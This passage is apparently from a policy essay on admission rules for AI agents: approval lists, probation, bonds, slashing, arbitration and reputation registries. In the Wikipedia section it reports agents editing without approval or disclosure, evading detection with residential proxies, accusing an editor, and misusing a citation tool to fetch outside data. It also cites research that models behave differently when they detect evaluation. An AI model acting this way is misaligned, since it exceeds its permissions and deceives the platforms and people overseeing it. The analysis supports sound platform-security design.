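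The seller risks little because it is paid before it delivers anything, so checking the buyer's identity would add cost for little benefit. The buyer faces more risk, since a dishonest seller could take the payment and send useless data.

### The case for a list

On a Fabric ledger, an injured member can trace each signature to an organisation that the other members chose to admit, whereas a victim on a permissionless ledger may know only the attacker's key. Fabric members can expel that organisation and, if they signed a contract with it when it joined, sue it.

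Members can also agree in advance who pays when something goes wrong, though a list doesn't settle this by itself. At the launch of the Trusted Agent Protocol, Visa had not published detailed guidance on disputes over agents' purchases. According to medianet, merchants in the expanded European programme can use a platform that handles complaints and chargebacks, in which a bank takes a payment back from the merchant. But a dispute process still needs a rule about who bears the loss if an approved agent buys the wrong thing.

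### Who admits the admitters

The main objection to a list is that those who control it may refuse an applicant because it is a competitor. On a Fabric ledger with ten members, the default rule requires six to approve a newcomer. Five members can therefore keep it out by doing nothing, and the software doesn't require them to give a reason.

Members can choose another threshold, but making it harder for incumbents to block a rival also makes it easier for attackers to admit an accomplice. If a ledger has n members and requires k approvals, an attacker who controls k of them can admit anyone, while n − k + 1 members can block anyone. For ten members, the choices look like this:

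| Approvals required | Members an attacker must control to admit an accomplice | Members who can block a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 (default) | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

The one-third limit suggests where to set the approval threshold. A ledger with ten validators fails if four of them are malicious. If the same ten organisations also vote on admission, and at most three are malicious, four approvals guarantee that at least one honest member approved the newcomer. Requiring six makes it easier for incumbents to block newcomers, and mainly adds protection against honest members approving a bad applicant by mistake. That protection can justify the higher threshold, since one careless member might approve anyone, but better checks on applicants would address the problem without giving rivals more power to block them.

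A low threshold also has to be hard to change. Every Fabric policy has a second policy that sets who may amend it, by default again a majority of administrators. Six incumbents could admit a newcomer under a generous rule and raise the threshold before the next applicant arrived. They could also admit their own subsidiaries, each of which would have a vote.

Visa approves agents for its list without a vote, so incumbents can't vote to block a rival, but an applicant also has no other members to win over. VentureBeat raises the concern that this process might favour large technology companies. Visa benefits when agents pay by card, which gives it a commercial reason to admit many of them, but less reason to admit one that steers shoppers towards a cheaper way to pay. Without published criteria, an outsider would have trouble telling whether Visa had refused such an agent for security or commercial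 reasons.

Established firms also have a role in x402, the main alternative. Coinbase has handed it to a foundation with 40 members, which began operating in July 2026. The 16 premier members include Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Stripe, Google and Cloudflare. The foundation governs the standard rather than a list of agents, so an agent with stablecoins can pay without permission from any of these firms. But if a later version required agents to identify themselves, the foundation would decide which credentials count, and several of its members already sell or issue such credentials or could easily start.

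## Probation: access that grows with a good record

A membership vote or an approved list settles most of an agent's rights on the day it enters, when the other members know least about it. Under probation, the platform owner admits the agent with low limits and raises them as the agent builds a good record. A payment network might let a newcomer hold $50 of customers' money at a time, then $500, then $5,000. A social site might limit how many strangers the agent can contact. The owner doesn't have to know on the first day whether the agent is honest, as long as the first limit is low enough that misjudging it would do little harm.

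### Time served and work done

Some platforms raise the limits after a set time. Moltbook lifted its first-day limits after 24 hours regardless of what the agent had done, and ClawHub required only a GitHub account that was a week old. Rules like these are easy to automate because a program only has to check a date. But a platform learns little from them about an account that does nothing while it waits.

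A platform can instead raise the limits after a set amount of good conduct, such as 20 completed orders without a complaint. An idle account then keeps its starting limits. But agents work fast. The Moltbook account eudaemon_0 posted or commented every two and a half minutes. At that pace, 20 small orders would take 50 minutes, and a customer may need days to notice that the work was bad. The operator could also place all 20 orders from its own accounts.

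Combining the two tests closes some of these gaps. The platform might require 20 orders over at least 30 days, from customers who have passed probation and don't share an operator with the agent. Each condition slows honest newcomers too, and in a small market some may never find 20 such customers.

### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Programs have edited Wikipedia since 2002, and the English edition has long put them through a conduct-based probation. Wikipedia's bot policy, in its May 2024 version, sets out the steps:

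1. The operator files a request that states precisely what the bot will do and links to any discussions showing that editors want it done. The operator should already be an editor in good standing with experience of similar work.
2. Other editors comment and ask questions. So do members of the Bot Approvals Group, experienced bot operators whom the community has chosen to judge requests.
3. A member of the group allows a short trial. The bot runs slowly enough for people to check its edits, and the operator reviews them and repairs any damage. The group can extend the trial if problems arise.
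4. If the trial goes well, the group approves the task and an editor with the power to assign user rights gives the account a "bot" flag.

The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes. Both effects increase risk, because the bot can do more and fewer people are watching. By custom, a bot still needs explicit approval to make more than 20 edits a minute.

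Approval covers a specific task rather than everything the bot might do. If a bot has approval to archive one project's discussions, its operator can change how old a thread must be before the bot archives it, but should apply again before archiving another project's pages. The operator of a bot with administrator powers must already be an administrator, and if the operator loses those powers for misconduct, the bot loses them too.

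Any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval or does more than its approval allows. Editors can also ask for an approved bot to be reviewed again, and it may then lose its approval and its flag. Both also lapse once the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years.

The process is easier for people the reviewers already know. The group can approve a simple task without a trial, especially for a trusted operator, and can quickly decline a controversial one, especially from a new editor. Wikipedia's *Not ready to be a bot operator* tells applicants whose requests were closed quickly to gain more experience, and adds that this has happened to some of the site's best operators. A volunteer can probably wait, but the delay might put a start-up out of business if an agent is its only product.

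Wikipedia has also tried relaxing the rules for who can become a reviewer. The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) describes a trial that opened the bot approvals group to anyone who had run or written bots, had programming experience, and understood both the bot policy and the group's role. The trial ended after a self-nominated member rushed through the approval of a bot that broke the policy. Reviewers in a probation system have a lot of power because they decide which applicants pass, so an attacker may find it easier to become a reviewer than to pass review.

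General-purpose agents fit this system badly, because an agent that chooses its own work could hardly state its task precisely enough to get a trial. In March 2024 a reviewer turned down even a bot for editing article categories as "too vague and open-ended", according to Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/Arjunaraocbot* (2024).

### AI agents that skipped the queue

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts what followed. Volunteers who check new articles recognised AI writing and flagged it on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built with OpenClaw and Anthropic's model Claude, and an editor blocked it. When the agent later used its talk page to accuse an editor of harassment, it lost the right to edit that page too. Gizmodo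 reports that the agent admitted on its blog that it had never applied for approval.

The bot rules gave editors clear grounds for blocking the agent but didn't help them detect it. Wikipedia wrote the rules for fast, repetitive programs, and TomWikiAssist edited at a human pace. The Wikipedian describes a second suspected agent, reported on 19 March, that ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic look as if it comes from someone's home. An undisclosed agent can register as a person and go through the much lighter probation that Wikipedia requires of people.

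Later that month Wikipedia tightened its rules on AI-written text. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* links the change to problems with both people and agents. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, announced that it had found edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the edits did not follow the rules on disclosure and approval. According to the foundation's statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the edits did not appear on pages that general readers see.

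Readers therefore lost very little, but some of the edits tried to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. Wikipedia lets operators make a few test edits on sandbox pages without approval, on the reasonable view that bad edits there do little harm. But the citation tool was useful for something unrelated to what readers see. A platform owner's limits for newcomers therefore have to cover every tool a newcomer can reach.

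The chat network Libera.Chat offers no probation to agent software that could in theory "wander". Its *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that the meeting reaffirmed a ban on such software because earlier agents had caused trouble for the people running them. The ban applies to what the software could do, so an agent can't earn entry by behaving well.

### Why the stakes start small

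*Cooperation in Community Interaction without Information Flows*, a 1996 paper by Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray, explains why partnerships between strangers tend to begin with small deals. According to Ray's summary, people in the model know nothing about a new partner's past. They begin with a testing phase and cooperate fully if it goes well. Some people are myopic, meaning that they care only about the present and will cheat any partner. Because of them, every new relationship starts cautiously, which gives everyone else a reason to stay with the partner they have.

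Agents on the open internet are in much the same position. Reid and colleagues use the term "open environments" for public infrastructure that no central authority governs. Nobody there keeps a shared record or raises anyone's limits, so each partner has to test an agent for itself.

Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, treats the poor early returns as a kind of bond that partners post to begin a relationship. She notes that two new partners may be tempted to skip the bond, since each would still have to post one to start again with anyone else. But if every pair skipped it, a cheat could move from partner to partner without losing anything. A platform owner can prevent this by imposing the same limits on everyone. Rival platforms are harder to coordinate, because any one of them could attract newcomers by waiving probation while relying on the others to keep theirs.

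Friedman and Resnick compare walking out on a partner in these models to dropping a name on a platform. In both cases, cooperation lasts only if starting again costs something. For an agent at stage k of its probation, the condition is

Gₖ ≤ Vₖ − V₁ + c.

Gₖ is the most the agent's operator can gain by cheating at that stage. Vₖ is what the operator can expect to earn from then on by staying honest, V₁ is what a newcomer can expect to earn, and c is the cost of a new identity. The right-hand side is what the operator loses by cheating and starting again.

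Suppose an honest agent earns $20 in its first month, $100 in its second and $400 in each month after that, and a new identity costs $5. An operator who cheats at the start of the third month and restarts under a new identity earns $20 and $100 over the next two months instead of $400 and $400, a loss of $680 before the $5 fee. An operator who does this a month earlier earns $20 and $100 instead of $100 and $400, a loss of $380 before the fee. In both cases, the operator earns as much as an honest agent after those two months, provided the operator stays on the platform.

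| Stage | Honest earnings per month | Earnings lost by starting again | Most that cheating can safely yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | $20 | $0 | $5 |
| Second month | $100 | $380 | $385 |
| Third month onwards | $400 | $680 | $685 |

If a cheating agent can keep whatever it holds, the last column also shows the most that customers should entrust to an agent at any one time. The first row is the strictest because an agent that cheats just after joining loses nothing by rejoining, so where accounts are free, customers should not entrust a new agent with anything worth stealing.

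The $680 that deters a cheat is also what an honest newcomer gives up by not having full access from the start. Higher limits require a longer probation. To let established agents hold $5,000, the platform would have to extend the second stage from one month to 16, and each honest newcomer would give up $5,180. Few would wait that long if another platform let them start work immediately.

Probation can also sort honest partners from cheats. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) describe small first stakes as a low-risk chance for people to show that they will cooperate and to find out whether others will. In *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), two partners who are unsure of each other decide together how much to put at stake. If they can keep renegotiating, the outcome that survives is one in which they start small. Watson's companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that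 cheats and cooperators separate more quickly under the best arrangements the partners could achieve. Even very pessimistic partners can then cooperate if both turn out to be good. A platform therefore has a reason to publish a schedule and stick to it, because a cheat who gives up early does so while the stakes are still small.

How much access a newcomer should get at first depends on the work. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) relates starting small to the risk of a project, the cost of finding another partner and the parties' ability to monitor each other. A seller has much less to gain by cheating if the marketplace can check a delivery before releasing the payment. Such a marketplace could therefore let new sellers take larger orders than one that learns of bad work only from complaints.

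### A thousand accounts that wait together

The inequality applies only if a cheat wants to keep earning money on the platform. An attacker who plans one theft doesn't care about future earnings, so probation deters the attacker only by imposing a wait.

Software can wait out a probation period at little cost. Suppose a platform lets each account hold $50 of other members' money after 30 days, and an account costs $0.10 a day to maintain. An attacker can maintain 1,000 accounts for those 30 days for $3,000, then take up to $50,000. An honest newcomer with one agent loses a month of business during the same wait.

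A longer wait does little to fix this. At $0.10 a day, the upkeep of each account would take 500 days to match the $50, and honest newcomers would have to wait just as long. The $0.10 is probably too high, since an idle account needs almost no computing.

The platform does better if all of an operator's accounts share one $50 limit, because the attacker must then pose as 1,000 operators. How much that helps depends on the identity check. If the check requires a US phone number, at $0.26 each, posing as 1,000 operators adds only $260 to the cost of the attack. If it requires a $50 security token, the total cost of the attack rises to $53,000, which is more than the attacker can steal through the accounts.

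A platform that can't tell operators apart could cap the total that all newcomers together may hold. If the cap is $10,000, an attacker can't take more than that, however many newcomer accounts they control. This protects members, but the attacker's accounts could use up the whole allowance and leave honest newcomers with nothing.

### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

Some attackers do real work to earn trust. Most versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a free set of file-compression tools. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements to Lasse Collin, the volunteer who maintained the tools largely alone. In 2022 several other accounts, probably fake, complained about the project's slow pace and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and gained the right to publish releases.

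Two releases of XZ Utils in early 2024 contained a backdoor. On affected machines, anyone with the secret key could have run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024, before it had reached most stable versions of Linux.

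Jia Tan would have passed almost any probation based on time or conduct. The patches submitted over more than two years were mostly genuine, and a longer trial would have produced more good ones. Collin's project could offer only the standing of a trusted volunteer, so in terms of the inequality, no realistic future there was worth as much as a backdoor that might have opened a huge number of servers.

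The weak point was the last stage, where exposure had no limit. A maintainer could publish a release that went out to Linux distributions without a second person's approval. If every release had needed two independent signatures, Jia Tan would have had to deceive or recruit someone else, however good the record. This is a heavy burden for a project with one tired volunteer, but a company that runs a skill registry could manage it for its most widely installed packages.

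The attack also took years of a skilled programmer's time, which probably kept it rare. Coding agents can now do much of that maintenance work. An attacker could have them build good records on a hundred small projects at once, then use whichever project became important.

### What a good record is worth after an update

Operators regularly replace the model behind an agent but keep its account and record. The operator's honesty presumably carries over, so a history of paying debts and settling disputes is still informative. The agent's competence may not carry over. Reid and colleagues describe current agents as sensitive to small changes in wording and as "jagged", meaning that they can be very good at one kind of task and poor at another. A new model may have different weak spots.

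A platform could therefore keep two records, one for the operator's dealings and one for the current version of the agent. If the platform erased both records at every update, honest operators would put off improvements, including security fixes, but if it always kept both, someone could buy a well-regarded account and put any software behind it. If it moved an updated agent back to the second stage of the example for a month, the agent could hold $385 instead of $685, and an honest operator would lose $300 in earnings. The platform can do this only if it knows about the update. The company that supplies a model may change it without telling operators, which changes thousands of agents on the same day.

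Needham, Edkins and colleagues also found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that language models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. An agent that behaves well during an obvious trial may therefore not continue to do so afterwards.

Probation improves the membership only to the extent that some attackers are impatient or clumsy. If none are, an operator who passes can even be slightly more likely to be an attacker than a new entrant. Suppose 1,000 operators enter a platform and 50 of them are attackers. During probation, 10% of the 950 honest operators fail because of bugs or misunderstandings, which leaves 855. If all 50 attackers are patient and careful enough to pass, they make up 5.5% of the remaining operators, up from 5%. If half of them cheat early and get caught, the share falls to 2.8%.

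Low limits protect members in either case. If each operator can hold at most $50, then 50 patient attackers can steal no more than $2,500 in total. If the platform raises everyone who passes to $5,000, the same attackers can steal $250,000. A cap also limits the damage when an outsider hijacks an honest agent, whose past conduct then no longer predicts what it will do. The platform owner should therefore base the highest limit on what members can afford to lose, even for agents with years of good conduct. An honest agent that wants to take a $20,000 order will then have to split it, turn it down or offer the customer some other security.

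## Fees and forfeitable bonds

An operator whose agent has reached its limit could offer the customer a bond, a deposit the operator forfeits if the agent breaks the rules. A platform can also require a bond from every entrant on the first day. Unlike probation, a bond can deter an attacker who plans to steal once and leave, because someone else already holds the money.

A fee is money the entrant never gets back. Proof of work, such as Douceur's computing puzzles, uses up time and electricity, and nobody receives anything. The three affect attackers differently:

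| | Fee | Bond | Proof of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Sybil attacker | Pays for every account | Locks up money for every account, but recovers it from those the platform doesn't catch | Solves a puzzle for every account, if necessary on rented machines |
| Whitewasher | Pays again after each ban | Loses one bond at each ban and has to post another | Solves another puzzle after each ban |
| Rich attacker | Can easily pay any fee that honest newcomers can afford | Can post the bond, but cheats only if the gain exceeds the expected loss | Buys faster machines and may pay less per puzzle than an honest newcomer |

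A bond can deter fake votes less than a much smaller fee. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 accounts for a week. A $5 fee per account would cost $5,000. A $50 bond per account ties up $50,000, but if the attacker can borrow at 8% a year and the platform catches none of the accounts, the attacker pays only $77 in interest. An honest member who stays for a year pays $4 in interest, almost as much as the fee. Keeping each bond for three months after the member leaves would raise the attacker's cost to more than $1,000.

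### How large the bond has to be

Let G be what an entrant gains from misconduct, p the probability that the platform catches it, and B the bond it then forfeits. The expected loss is pB, so misconduct doesn't pay if

pB ≥ G, or B ≥ G/p.

If G is $500 and the platform catches one cheat in four, the bond must be $2,000, assuming the cheat keeps the $500 even when caught. If the platform can recover the $500 from those it catches, $1,500 is enough. The detection rate has a larger effect. If cheats keep the $500, the bond falls to $625 at a detection rate of 80% and rises to $10,000 at 5%.

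G has to include everything the agent can take before anyone stops it. An agent that can cheat ten customers of $500 each before the first complaint arrives needs a bond of $20,000. If the operator can withdraw the bond before customers notice the problem, p is effectively zero. A bond sized this way also can't deter someone who gains outside the platform, such as a competitor who would pay a lot to ruin the platform's reputation.

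### What it costs an honest operator

An honest operator gets the $2,000 bond back but can't use the money in the meantime. A large company that can raise money at 8% a year gives up $160 a year, and a small developer who pays 20% gives up $400. Both also risk losing the bond by mistake. If that happens to 2% of honest operators each year, the expected loss is another $40 a year for each of them.

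| Yearly cost of a $2,000 bond | Capital at 8% | Capital at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Money locked up | $160 | $400 |
| Risk of wrongful forfeiture | $40 | $40 |
| Total | $200 | $440 |

An agent that would earn $300 a year is therefore worth running for the company but not for the developer, although both are honest. Many small operators couldn't borrow the $2,000 at all. Wrongful forfeiture also weakens the deterrent, because cheating then raises an operator's chance of losing the bond by only 23 percentage points, from 2% to 25%. To compensate, the bond has to rise to $500/0.23, or about $2,174.

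Some proposed stakes are much larger. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing agent economies, calculates a stake of $376,259 for each high-risk task in its moderate scenario. In a variant with a stake of $324,000, locking up the money costs about $89 a day, which implies an annual cost of capital of roughly 10%. *AgentCity* acknowledges that only operators with cheap or idle capital could sensibly take on such tasks.

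Larger bonds may also make honest agents work less hard. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that chooses how hard to work and posts a bond in proportion to the business it handles. The cost of the bond makes extra business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to earn a better reputation. They recommend the smallest bond that prevents cheating. If the bond cost more than the agent earned in fees, honest work would lose money and the bond might even encourage cheating, though they leave that case for later research.

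### Faults that code can prove

A platform that requires bonds needs a way to decide when an entrant forfeits one. On the Ethereum blockchain, software makes this decision for validators, whose stake is in the network's currency, ether. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* lists three offences: signing two different blocks for the same slot, voting twice for the same target, and casting a vote that contradicts an earlier one in a particular way. Each offence leaves two conflicting signed messages, which another validator reports. The software can then confirm the fault without judging intent. Ethereum's developers explained in *validated staking on eth2 1 incentives* (2020) that a validator doesn't lose its stake in this way merely for being offline.

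The penalty depends on how many validators commit an offence at about the same time. Figment's *Beyond the Basics* explains that an offender first loses 1/4096 of its balance, and later loses a percentage equal to three times the percentage of all stake that was at fault during the same 36 days. Each offender loses 15% if 5% of the stake is at fault, and everything if a third is. The rule therefore punishes coordinated attacks far more heavily than isolated mistakes. Agent platforms should be careful about copying it, because one bad model update can make thousands of honest agents fail on the same day.

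Forfeitures were rare in the early years of Ethereum's staking system. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 from the system's launch to 15 May 2023. Some were probably accidental. *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021) reports that the first was allegedly an accident, and explains that an operator who moves a validator to another machine without its voting history can end up signing conflicting messages.

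Automatic forfeiture also makes extortion possible. Someone who steals a validator's signing key can use it on a second machine to commit the offence deliberately. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) points out that the thief can demand a ransom, and can carry out the threat even while the victim is trying to withdraw. An honest operator whose agent is hijacked would be open to the same threat, since the operator would lose the bond for what the hijacker did.

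Two conflicting signatures can show that a validator voted twice, but most misconduct by agents, such as delivering a bad translation or lying about the data they sell, leaves no such proof.

### Platform owners and accusers

A platform owner can judge cases that code can't. Nookplot, a registry for agents, lets its owner require a stake at registration. Only the owner can take an agent's stake as a penalty for spam or malicious behaviour, and the money goes to the registry's treasury, which therefore gains even from wrongful forfeitures. So far this is mostly a design, because the owner can leave staking switched off and the contract address in the documentation is on a test network.

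Paying forfeited bonds to victims removes that conflict of interest but rewards false accusations. If a customer could collect a $2,000 bond by complaining about a $50 job, and filing a complaint cost $50, a false complaint would be profitable on average if it had more than a 2.5% chance of success. The platform could limit the customer's compensation to the $50 actually lost and destroy the rest of the bond. Then only a competitor who wanted the agent gone would profit from a false accusation. Requiring accusers to pay a deposit, which they lose if their complaint fails, would discourage some of these accusations too.

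### Juries of token holders

UMA is a blockchain service that settles disputed facts, mostly for betting markets, and a platform could use something similar to decide forfeitures. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes how it works. Someone posts a bond and makes a claim, such as "this agent never delivered". If nobody challenges the claim within a set period, which ranges from two hours to two days, UMA accepts it. People dispute about 1.5% of claims. Holders of UMA's token vote on those, and holders with more tokens get more votes. Voters on the losing side lose some of their stake.

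This penalty is meant to make people vote for the truth, since they can expect others to do the same. But if a large holder openly backs a false answer, small holders may vote for it too to protect their money. In March 2025, a holder of about 25% of UMA's votes changed the outcome of a $7 million market on the betting site Polymarket, according to *Accord* (2026), a proposal for a rival arbitration system.

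*SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and that 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide a vote. One person may hold several wallets, which would make the concentration worse, while an exchange may hold tokens for many customers in a single wallet.

Kleros, another arbitration service, draws a jury instead. A person's chance of being drawn is proportional to their stake, but each juror has an equal vote. *Accord* explains that each appeal doubles the jury and adds one more juror, so a jury of three grows to seven and then to 15. If one party holds 25% of the stake and everyone else is honest, that party's chance of controlling a majority falls from about 16% on a jury of three to 7% on seven and 2% on 15. But appeals help an attacker who holds more than half of the stake, because a larger jury is more likely to reflect that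 majority.

Concentration can also keep newcomers out directly. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain systems for agents, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note that Bittensor, a network that rewards AI services, gives validator permits to participants by the rank of their stakes. When the number of ranked places is limited, a newcomer has to outbid someone who already holds one, whereas anyone with $2,000 can meet a fixed bond of that size.

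### Paid evaluators

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard for agent jobs on Ethereum in which a single evaluator decides whether the provider gets paid:

1. The client creates a job with a deadline and names the evaluator.
2. The client and provider agree on a price, and the client pays it into escrow, an account that neither of them controls.
3. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it.
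4. The evaluator approves the work, which releases the payment, or rejects it, which refunds the client. If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

The money in escrow belongs to the client, and the provider posts no bond. A provider that delivers nothing loses only its time. The escrow protects the client's payment, but not the files or passwords the client may have shared for the job.

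The evaluator can be the client, who could then keep useful work and reject it to get a refund. A third-party evaluator has an incentive to approve, because the standard's sample code pays the evaluator's fee only for an approval. The draft includes no appeal process and tells users to rely on reputation or staking for valuable jobs.

Sun and colleagues tested this escrow on jobs whose results software could check exactly. When a named evaluator had sole control, the escrow paid for all 12 incorrect submissions and only eight of 16 correct ones. Some of the evaluators in these cases misbehaved, so the results show which errors the escrow allows, not how often they happen. When the provider could instead call an automatic checker, the escrow paid for all 16 correct submissions and none of the incorrect ones. This method suits jobs such as sorting a list, where software can check the result,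 but not jobs such as writing an essay.

For an essay, the evaluator would probably be a language model. Sun and colleagues had 14 models judge 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. One, Qwen3.5 9B, approved 19 of the 72 answers that people had rated below the cut-off and withheld approval from 19 of the 48 good ones. Requiring a second model to agree hardly helped. Gemma 4 gave a usable verdict on 17 of the 19 wrongly approved answers and approved all 17.

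Evaluators can post bonds too. If a job needs t approvals and an evaluator who gives a false one loses a bond b with probability q, an attacker who gains g has to compensate all t evaluators for their expected losses. Bribery is then unprofitable if b > g/(tq). For a gain of $5,000, three approvals and a one-in-four chance of catching each false one, each evaluator needs a bond of more than $6,667. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant proposes a minimum stake, a waiting period for new evaluators and random assignment, so that a client can't choose a friend as evaluator.

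None of this prevents honest mistakes, and an attacker who can produce work that fools the evaluators doesn't need to bribe them. Adding evaluators helps little if they make the same mistakes. By the formula that Sun and colleagues use, n evaluators whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred evaluators are equivalent to about three independent ones.

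### When checking costs more than the job

Many agent payments are too small to pay for any of these judges. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a median of one cent across 66 million payments made through x402 between March and August 2026. Evaluators may charge a minimum of $1.00, a hundred times as much. Even recording a payment on a blockchain cost more than the median payment, at an average of 1.7 cents. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a mean payment of 5.5 cents on the Base network, less than a fifth of a typical card processor's fixed charge of 30 cents.

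A percentage fee is too small to pay an evaluator for very small jobs, since 5% of one cent is almost nothing. One developer testing the Ethereum standard replaced the percentage with a fixed fee for small jobs, according to a post in the *ERC-8183* discussion. The fixed fee pays the evaluator properly but may make the smallest jobs not worthwhile.

The platform could instead check a random sample of payments and use a bond to make up for the low chance of detection. If each check costs $1 and the platform checks one payment in 1,000, the average cost is a tenth of a cent per payment. A seller who cheats a buyer out of one cent then has a 0.1% chance of being caught, so the deterrence condition requires a bond of $0.01/0.001, or $10. Even at 20% annual interest, posting the bond costs an honest seller only $2 a year. The sellers whom Jin and colleagues observed took in an average of about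 $7.60 a month, so most could probably afford it, although a few busy sellers may account for much of that average.

### Bonds that grow with exposure

A single bond for everyone is too small for an agent with large orders and too large for most newcomers. The platform can instead set each agent's bond at its exposure divided by p, the probability of catching a cheat. If the platform catches one cheat in four, an agent that holds $50 of customers' money posts $200, and an agent that holds $5,000 posts $20,000. At 20% interest, the $200 bond costs a newcomer $40 a year, compared with $400 for a $2,000 bond.

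An attacker gains nothing by splitting its holdings across many accounts. A thousand accounts holding $50 each must post bonds totaling $200,000, the same amount that one account holding $50,000 would post. The platform therefore doesn't need to know which accounts share an operator, as it does to enforce shared limits under probation.

Four dollars of bond for every dollar of exposure is still a lot, and only a higher chance of forfeiture can reduce it. Gatta and colleagues assume that a cheat always loses both its bond and its reputation. In one of their simulations, a cheat could take 70% of the business it handled, while an honest agent earned 6%. Bonds of no more than 30% of that business were enough to make honesty the better choice in every case. A marketplace that holds each payment until it has checked the work might come close to meeting those assumptions. A bond is harder to set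 when the possible damage isn't financial, such as a leak of a customer's medical records.

### Sponsors, pools and insurers

A sponsor with cheaper capital can post the bond for a newcomer. In the $2,000 example, a sponsor that borrows at 8% and expects to lose 2% of its bonds must charge $200 a year plus a profit, compared with the $440 it would otherwise cost the developer. But unless the sponsor can recover a forfeited bond from the operator, the bond gives the operator no reason to behave, so the sponsor needs to know who the operator is. If the sponsor is an established competitor, it also gets a say in who may enter.

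*AgentCity* suggests that small operators pool their money for a shared bond and split any losses. This lowers the cost of entry but can undo the deterrent. If ten operators share a $2,000 bond equally, a member who cheats for $500 has an expected loss of only $50. Members would have to make the cheat repay the others, or admit only operators they trust.

An insurer can charge each operator according to risk. In the scheme simulated in *Quantifying Trust* (2026), the insurer asks for almost no deposit on a low-risk job and nearly the full amount on a high-risk one. It returns the deposit if nothing goes wrong, and otherwise covers any loss beyond the deposit. This suits a newcomer whose software the insurer can test, but not one it can judge only by a track record.

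Charging everyone the same premium avoids that problem but overcharges customers with low-risk agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) estimates that, with a flat price for each product, these customers would subsidise those with financial agents by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and then leave. Insurers also have little experience with agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that ordinary business policies still cover most agent risk without pricing it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) therefore recommends making sponsors liable at first and moving to insurance and stakes as the market matures. A platform that required insurance today might exclude honest newcomers because no insurer would quote them a price.

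### Refunds after good conduct

A platform can also return part of the bond as an agent builds a record, much as the game store Steam returns its listing fee once a game has sold enough. The record can replace part of the bond because an operator who is caught would lose the record's value by starting again under a new name. If that loss is L, the condition becomes p(B + L) ≥ G. In the earlier probation example, an agent in its third month had $685 to lose in this way, so the platform could refund $685 and keep $1,315, and a $500 theft would still not pay.

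But a patient attacker who plans to leave after the theft can lose only the bond. The expected loss is then a quarter of $1,315, or $329, so the theft is profitable. Refunds for good conduct therefore weaken the bond against the attacker that probation can't deter. Refunding the money is safer when the agent's exposure falls, or after it has left and its last customers have had time to complain.

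## Reputation scores and trust networks

Some open networks have no owner to hold bonds or limit what newcomers can do. Each member decides for itself whether to deal with an agent, often by looking up what others have reported about it. Reputation therefore works as an entry rule that each member applies separately. A new agent can register in seconds and still earn nothing, because every buyer wants an agent with a track record.

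### An open registry on public blockchains

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. A reputation registry stores feedback about each agent. The standard also describes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, possibly backed by stakes, but nobody seems to have deployed that registry as of May 2026.

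*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) originally required an agent to authorise each client before the client could rate it. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept that requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but warned that false identities could still inflate them. The version in use since January 2026 has neither restriction, so anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate it, using almost any number. This prevents agents from choosing their reviewers, but it also lets a competitor give an agent low ratings without ever having bought anything from it.

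For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains from the launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
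| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. Across all chains, 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, shared the same one-sentence description of a trading agent. The share of working agents may be even lower than the figure in the table, because a service listed in a file can be offline. But an empty registration isn't necessarily part of an attack. An account associated with Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, as a platform might when it signs up users.

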